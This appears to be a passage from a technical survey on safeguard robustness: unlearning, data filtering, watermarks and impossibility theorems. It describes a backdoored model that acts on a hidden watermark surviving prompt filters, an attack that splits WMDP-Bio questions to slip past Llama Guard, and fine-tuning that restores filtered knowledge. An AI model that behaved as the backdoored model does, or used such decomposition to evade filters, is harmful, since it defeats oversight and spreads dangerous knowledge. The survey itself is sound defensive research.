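A developer who has already trained a model on dangerous material can still get some of the benefit of filtering through distillation, which means training one model, the student, to copy another model's outputs. Lee and colleagues unlearned a subject from a model and then distilled the result into a student that started with random weights. The student copied the useful behaviour but not the hidden knowledge, and in some cases it resisted relearning the subject almost as well as a model trained on perfectly filtered data.

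Training a new model this way is expensive, so they also tried damaging the old one and repairing it. They replaced the unlearned model's weights θ with

(1 − α)θ + αβN

where N is random noise, β sets the size of the noise and α sets how much of the original model to erase. They then distilled the unlearned model into this damaged copy. At α = 0 the weights don't change, and at α = 1 nothing of them remains. A larger α made relearning slower but required more training to repair the model.

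At the strongest settings, the method matched the robustness of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60–80% of the compute. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires classifying all of it. Developers often distil large models into smaller ones anyway, and they could unlearn dangerous subjects first with little extra compute.

The method worked less well on a realistic task. When Lee and colleagues applied it to Google's Gemma-2-2B, it slowed relearning of WMDP material but lowered MMLU scores by 4.88% on average, a tradeoff similar to that of other methods. They attribute this to too little training, since they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as Gemma was originally trained on. That is plausible, because more repair training removed the damage in the smaller models, but they didn't test whether it would do the same for Gemma.

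### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

A model that has never learned a fact can still use it if someone supplies it. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 questions generated from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breakers largely prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

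The attacker must still find the right papers and could read them without a model, so the model's help is limited when the answer is in a single abstract. A capable model would add more if it could combine many papers into a plan or correct the attacker's mistakes, which these questions didn't test.

The same ability can reduce the loss to legitimate users. *Deep Ignorance* points out that a company hosting a filtered model could connect it to a database of dual-use knowledge for trusted users only. A vaccine researcher could then ask about a virus missing from the model's training data. Circuit breakers strong enough to stop an attacker who supplies the missing information would also stop the researcher, unless the company removed them for trusted users. However, a database may not fully replace training. Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that even fine-tuning a model on a subject afterwards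 may work less well than including it in pretraining.

### Where filtering fails

Filtering seems to work for knowledge that depends on many specific facts, and much less well for behaviour. *Deep Ignorance* tested attacks on a 1.7-billion-parameter model that another team had trained without toxic and harmful text. The model was only slightly harder to fine-tune into compliance than an unfiltered model, and more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of compliance. A model needs no rare information to be rude or to agree to a request, so it can learn either behaviour from very little text.

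Casper and colleagues report that filtering also failed for some narrow scientific topics, and that one implementation was ineffective on OpenAI's gpt-oss models. They consider it an open question whether filtering can separate closely connected abilities, such as attacking and defending computer systems. A model might also infer dangerous facts from harmless text that the filter left in.

It is unclear whether filtering will become easier or harder as models grow. Rathi and Radford found that filtering suppressed medical knowledge more effectively in larger models. But larger models learn more from each example, so a few missed documents might have a greater effect. Casper and colleagues say it is uncertain whether larger models need more extensive filtering.

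Filtering mistakes are expensive to correct. As Casper and colleagues note, a developer may discover only at the end of a long training run that the filter didn't work, and may then have to start again. If the filter removed too much, the developer can train the model on the missing text, but the model has never seen the subject, which slows the developer down just as it slows an attacker. A hospital or vaccine laboratory that downloads the model faces the same difficulty. Unlike SpecDef, filtering doesn't prevent people from fine-tuning the model on other subjects.

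### A counterexample or a displaced cost?

Filtering is a counterexample to the claim that a tamper-resistant model must be less capable in general. In *Deep Ignorance*, the weakly filtered model matched the unfiltered one on general tests, and the researchers attacked the same models they had tested for usefulness. Filtering gives only limited resistance to tampering, but it still outperforms methods such as TAR, which damaged general ability far more.

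Filtering isn't a counterexample to the tradeoff for dual-use knowledge, because the loss of usefulness is largely moved elsewhere rather than avoided. *Deep Ignorance* used high-school and college questions to check that the models kept harmless biology knowledge. It left out virology and medical genomics because they overlapped too much with WMDP-Bio, but a vaccine researcher would be likely to notice a loss in those subjects. The keyword list includes "inactivated vaccine", "microcephaly" and "bioinformatics", and the strong filter discards any document that contains two listed terms.

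Better filters can avoid part of this loss. When the researchers kept every document that the classifier rated as more likely harmless than not, the share removed from the main training stage fell from 8.42% to 0.94%. Token filtering could save harmless passages inside the documents still removed. But filtering, like unlearning, can't remove facts that attackers need while keeping those same facts for vaccine researchers.

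Filtering more widely may also add little tamper-resistance. In the Wikipedia experiment, a model trained without biology took 325 steps to relearn it. Removing medicine, chemistry and environmental science as well raised this only to 350 steps, an 8% increase, and the model lost much of what it would have learned about those three subjects.

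## Whether one argument covers all the mechanisms

Watermarks, filters, unlearning and open-weight safeguards seem to face similar conflicts. An attacker has many ways to reach the same goal, and the developer can't block them all without hindering other people. If one theorem covered all these protections, developers would know in advance how much usefulness they must give up for any new one. Two published theorems directly connect different protections, but neither proves that tamper-resistance has to reduce usefulness.

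### Watermark, defence or transferable attack

Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, proved that every classification task a computer can learn allows at least one of three things. They define each as a game between two players, Alice and Bob, who have limited computation:

- **Watermark.** Alice trains an accurate classifier and gives it to Bob with some test inputs, which he must label. She wins if he gets many of them wrong and can't tell them from ordinary inputs. Someone who trained a separate model with as much computation as Alice must be able to label them correctly, so Bob's errors show that he is using her model.
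- **Adversarial defence.** Bob trains an accurate classifier and shows it to Alice, who sends inputs meant to fool it. He wins if he notices the attack whenever her inputs cause many errors, and rarely raises a false alarm.
- **Transferable attack.** Alice sends inputs without giving Bob a model or seeing his. She wins if they look ordinary but cause many errors for anyone with no more computation than she has.

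To see why one of these must exist, imagine that Alice tries to watermark a classifier and Bob tries to remove the mark. Each picks from a finite but enormous list of possible programs, so each has a best strategy. If Bob's usually wins, he can use it as a defence by running his mark-removing program on any inputs he receives and flagging them if the program's labels differ too often from his classifier's. If Alice's wins, her inputs fool anyone with little computing power. Either someone with more computing power can label them correctly, which gives her a watermark, or nobody with as much computing power as Alice can, which gives her a transferable attack.

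As a rule of thumb, the theorem implies that if a defence exists against an attacker who uses T operations, a defender needs at most about T² operations to build it. This limit can be impractically large. An attacker can perform 10¹⁵ operations in a few seconds on one leading chip of 2024, but the corresponding limit of 10³⁰ operations would take 25,000 such chips thousands of years. A defence for a particular task may need far fewer operations.

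Transferable attacks do exist, at least for tasks built from cryptography. In one example, the classifier must learn which side of a hidden line each point on a circle falls on, and half of the points are encrypted. Alice learns roughly where the line is, chooses a point very close to it and encrypts that point. Bob can't distinguish it from any other encrypted point. If Alice's own error rate is 1%, a Bob with about a hundred times her computation might mislabel only 0.1% of ordinary points, but would mislabel about 5% of hers. (An encrypted point in this task has several correct labels, so it falls slightly outside the main theorem.)

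"At least one" also allows for more than one. The VC dimension of a set of labelling rules is the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. For tasks where it is bounded, Głuch and colleagues show that Bob can defend himself even against an attacker with unlimited computation. Some of these tasks also allow a watermark, but only against a Bob with too little computation to learn the task himself. The watermark and the defence can coexist because they make different assumptions about how much computation the opposing party has.

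These backdoor watermarks identify a copied classifier rather than a piece of generated text. Each is a set of hidden inputs on which the copy's outputs reveal its origin. The watermark is also a weakness, since anyone who knows the hidden inputs can make the classifier fail. Removing the watermark is therefore much like defending against attacks. Neither has to lower ordinary accuracy, because the theorem in every case requires an accurate classifier. The conflict is between two kinds of security, and the proof does not cover text watermarks such as KGW.

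### A watermark that defeats a filter

The second theorem does involve marks in text. Some filters rewrite a suspicious prompt instead of blocking it, hoping to destroy any hidden instruction while preserving the meaning. Ball and colleagues proved that a robust watermark can defeat such a filter. Suppose the filter may make only certain edits, and someone has an undetectable watermark that survives all of them. The attack then works as follows:

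1. The attacker and a malicious model share the watermark's secret key.
2. The attacker uses an ordinary text generator, with the watermark switched on, to write an innocent-looking prompt.
3. The filter rewrites the prompt or rejects it.
4. The model checks what it receives for the watermark. If it finds the mark, it produces something harmful. Otherwise it behaves normally.

Rewriting prompts fails because the watermark survives the edits the filter is allowed to make. The filter can't detect the watermark without the key, so if it rejected watermarked prompts, it would have to reject harmless ones at almost the same rate. Misbehaving for ordinary users would expose the model, but the watermark's low false positive rate prevents this.

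The attacker here wants the watermark to survive the filter's edits, just as a teacher wants one to survive a student's. Watermarks that survive edits better would therefore help both developers who want to label text and anyone who had planted a backdoor of this kind. As with the backdoor watermarks, this is a conflict between protections.

The theorem assumes a model that someone has deliberately built to detect the mark, so it has little bearing on a developer filtering prompts for its own model. The mark in this construction also only triggers harmful behaviour, without conveying a particular question.

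Whether the theorem applies in practice depends on which edits a watermark can survive. In text with little freedom of wording, known undetectable schemes are guaranteed to survive deliberate edits to only a small fraction of the words, so the theorem may not apply to a filter that paraphrases the whole prompt. The random-walk proof suggests that a filter with complete freedom to rewrite could remove any mark. But a filter has less freedom than a student rewriting an essay, because it must preserve what an honest user asked for.

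### Attempts at a general theorem

The closest published attempt at a general result is by Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*. They asked Claude Opus 5.5 for ways to make a coworker unhappy, and it declined. When they said that a coworker might be trying to do this to them and asked what to look out for, it listed tactics that a bully could use just as well.

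They model such cases as a game between a defender and an attacker in which one player's gain is the other's loss. An AI advises both and doesn't know who is asking. They prove that three conditions can't all hold:

- The AI always tells the defender enough to work out her best strategy.
- In at least one game, the attacker doesn't learn enough to work out his.
- Both players receive the same advice.

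The proof relies on a best strategy being harder to find from scratch than from the other player's best strategy. Finding one from scratch can take a long calculation that researchers believe is hard to speed up with parallel processors. But in almost all such games, anyone who knows one player's best strategy can find the other's by solving a set of linear equations. Advice that completely solves the defender's problem therefore lets an attacker with enough computation find their own best strategy.

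This tradeoff is real, but it concerns perfect help, and Mattsson and colleagues also give a game in which partial advice avoids it. The game has four equally likely situations. Knowing the situation lets the defender win in two of them and the attacker win in the other two. If the AI always reveals the situation, or never does, the defender wins half the time. If it reveals only the two situations that favour her, she wins three quarters of the time. Similarly, a chatbot might advise someone to keep notes and talk to a manager, which is more useful to a victim than to a bully. In other games, no public advice helps the defender, so the size of the tradeoff depends on the problem.

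The theorem also doesn't apply if the AI can tell the players apart. A developer could vet users, or the AI could ask questions that a victim could answer more easily than a bully. A bully can lie, so questioning works only if the AI can verify the answers or if imitating a victim takes real effort.

Other general results have premises that many actual protections don't satisfy. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves that a defence placed around a model (a wrapper) can't eliminate every failure if it preserves usefulness and is continuous. A continuous wrapper treats very similar prompts in very similar ways, so a barely harmful prompt must get almost the same treatment as its harmless neighbour. A filter that blocks everything above a threshold isn't continuous, because two nearly identical prompts can fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

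For refusal training, *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) derives a tradeoff between safety and usefulness under the assumption that certain functions inside the model are so regular that their behaviour on a small patch of inputs determines their behaviour across a whole region. This assumption is natural only where the model's discrete structure stays fixed, for example where every input takes the same route through its components.

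*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) makes a still broader argument, extending Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that robust security and alignment have inherent limits. But a system that refuses every request is safe from jailbreaks, so an argument about lost usefulness must also specify what the system has to answer. The earlier *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2022) does start from a measure of usefulness, accuracy. It argues that high accuracy seems to require memorising huge amounts of user-written data, some of it private and some from fake accounts. This makes models vulnerable to leaks and poisoned data, which are different problems from the removal of a protection.

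### A reconstruction of the general argument

None of these results covers everything from watermarks to filtered training data. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a policy paper, calls the weaknesses of watermarks "analogous" to the ease of fine-tuning away a model's guardrails, but an analogy isn't a proof. The following argument is a reconstruction of what the separate proofs have in common, not a published theorem:

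1. A useful system leaves many useful behaviours available, such as different good answers, different ways to ask a question or different ways to fine-tune a model.
2. An attacker can move cheaply among these behaviours without losing what they want.
3. The developer can't distinguish the attacker's moves from legitimate use.
4. Therefore either the protection fails, or the developer blocks legitimate use as well.

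The step from the third premise to the conclusion can be made exact. Let a be the share of attacks that a protection stops and b the share of similar-looking legitimate uses that it blocks. Let δ be the largest gap between these two rates that any test available to the developer could achieve. Then, by definition,

b ≥ a − δ

If δ is 0.05, a developer who stops 90% of attacks must block at least 85% of the similar-looking legitimate uses. A low refusal rate across all traffic can hide this loss.

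*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) proves a related limit on information. Suppose a chatbot may reveal at most ε about the answer to any forbidden question. A legitimate user can then learn at most

ε + U + H

where U is the part of their own question that the forbidden answer wouldn't settle, and H is what the reply reveals about harmless answers to the forbidden question. (The limit uses whichever forbidden question and attacker make U + H smallest.) If the user and the attacker want the same answer, U is zero. If their questions have little in common, U can be large and the limit hardly matters.

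### Where the premises fail

| Protection | Many useful behaviours | Cheap movement | Looks like legitimate use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text watermarks | Yes, for most prose | Usually, with good editing tools | Yes |
| Filters | Yes | Often, but disguises can spoil answers | Mainly for dual-use requests |
| Unlearning | Yes | With most methods | Mainly for dual-use facts |
| Open-weight safeguards | Yes, if users can fine-tune | Yes, with most methods | When both need similar training data |
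| Filtered training data | Yes | Depends on the attacker's text and method | Mainly for dual-use facts |

The argument fits text watermarks best. A prompt with only one good answer violates the first premise, but it also leaves no room for a watermark. The second premise is less certain, because automated judges make mistakes. The third holds because a detector must not flag people's own writing. If it does, it harms the writers it wrongly accuses, not the quality of the model's prose.

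The third premise often fails for filters because a better classifier can learn to recognise a disguised request. The second premise can fail too. For example, attacks that evaded Anthropic's filters also lowered the model's science scores.

However, an attacker can make the third premise more accurate by splitting a forbidden question into harmless ones. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* automated this with a small model that questions a larger one and combines the answers. The test questions came from WMDP-Bio, and the filter Llama Guard flagged all of them when asked directly. With Mistral-7B as the attacker, an attack typically took six questions and triggered the filter 0.34 times on average. A method that disguised the whole question triggered it 1.15 times and extracted less than half as much information. Llama Guard is a fairly small filter, and a developer who examined all of an account's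 questions together would have more evidence of an attack.

A filter that can't tell who is asking can also allow a partial answer, rather than only a full answer or a refusal. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tests models on benign, dual-use and malicious versions of the same task. When a model's replies to both the benign and dual-use versions were safe, its usefulness score was only 0.04 lower for the dual-use one. This suggests that careful partial answers can preserve much of a full answer's usefulness, though the comparison leaves out tasks where the model gave an unsafe reply to either version, which may be the hardest.

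For unlearning, the third premise takes a different form. Nobody screens requests to a released model, so the developer must find a single change to the weights that removes knowledge of one subject and keeps knowledge of related ones. The entanglement bound assumes that overlapping activations make this impossible, but a method may be able to use differences elsewhere in the network.

*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) offers some evidence that it can. Its method, Token Inoculation, lowered a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's WMDP-Bio score from 79.2% to 17.9%, while its MMLU score fell from 79.7% to 74.2%. The method also preserved more virology knowledge than others did at the same WMDP-Bio score. But a WMDP-Bio score well below chance suggests that the model can still identify the right answers but selects others, or doesn't answer in the expected form. If the knowledge is still there, fine-tuning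 might recover it, and neither score measures that.

With open-weight safeguards, both outcomes in the conclusion can occur together. SpecDef blocks legitimate fine-tuning along with harmful fine-tuning, which makes the model less useful. Yet Rosati and colleagues proved that an informed attacker can undo any defence of this type by enlarging the model. The third premise would not hold for a safeguard that recognised harmful training data, except where users and attackers need similar texts.

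### Is missing knowledge expensive to restore?

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can lack information about a subject and still learn it quickly. This casts doubt on filtered training data as an exception to the second premise. It had seemed the clearest one, because an attacker must teach the model a subject it has never seen. In the paper's simplest example, a model multiplies its input, which is 1 or −1, by a weight *a*. The right answer is the input itself. With *a* set to 0, the model always outputs 0, which gives no information about the right answer, but a single training step can change *a* to 1 and make every answer correct.

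They then attacked the models from *Deep Ignorance*. A language model compares tokens by multiplying numbers called queries and keys. Multiplying all the queries by 8 and dividing all the keys by 8 doesn't change the model's answers, but it does affect how fast different weights change during training. The table shows accuracy on WMDP-Bio after 293 training steps.

| Model | Queries multiplied by | Questions used in training | Held-out questions |
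|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 1 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered | 8 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rescaling closed the gap on the training questions and could even make the unfiltered model look more resistant than the filtered one. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues conclude that filtering may add little or no tamper-resistance after accounting for this effect.

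The held-out results support a weaker conclusion, that the second premise can't be ruled out just because the developer removed the data. Someone has to attack the model in many ways and measure how much work it takes. The results don't support a stronger conclusion because the filtered model still finished 6 points behind the unfiltered one, compared with 15 before rescaling, and a fair test would find the fastest scaling for each model. There were also only three runs of each attack, and the training text was again test questions rather than scientific papers, so part of the gain may be familiarity with the test.

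### A narrower argument that covers more

The reconstruction applies to refusal training, filters, unlearning and filtered data alike only in the simple case where a legitimate user and an attacker need the same fact and look the same to the system. That case requires no cryptography, geometry or assumption about training. The accuracy theorem for classifiers has a similar basis, because its attacker can make one class's most useful features look like the other's.

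This narrower argument limits only what a system can offer to people it can't tell apart. It doesn't explain why removing a text watermark is easy, or why ordinary fine-tuning undoes refusals. It also doesn't imply any loss of general ability, such as the drop in reasoning after some refusal training.

A developer who hosts a model can escape the limit by verifying users, but everyone who downloads an open-weight model gets the same one.
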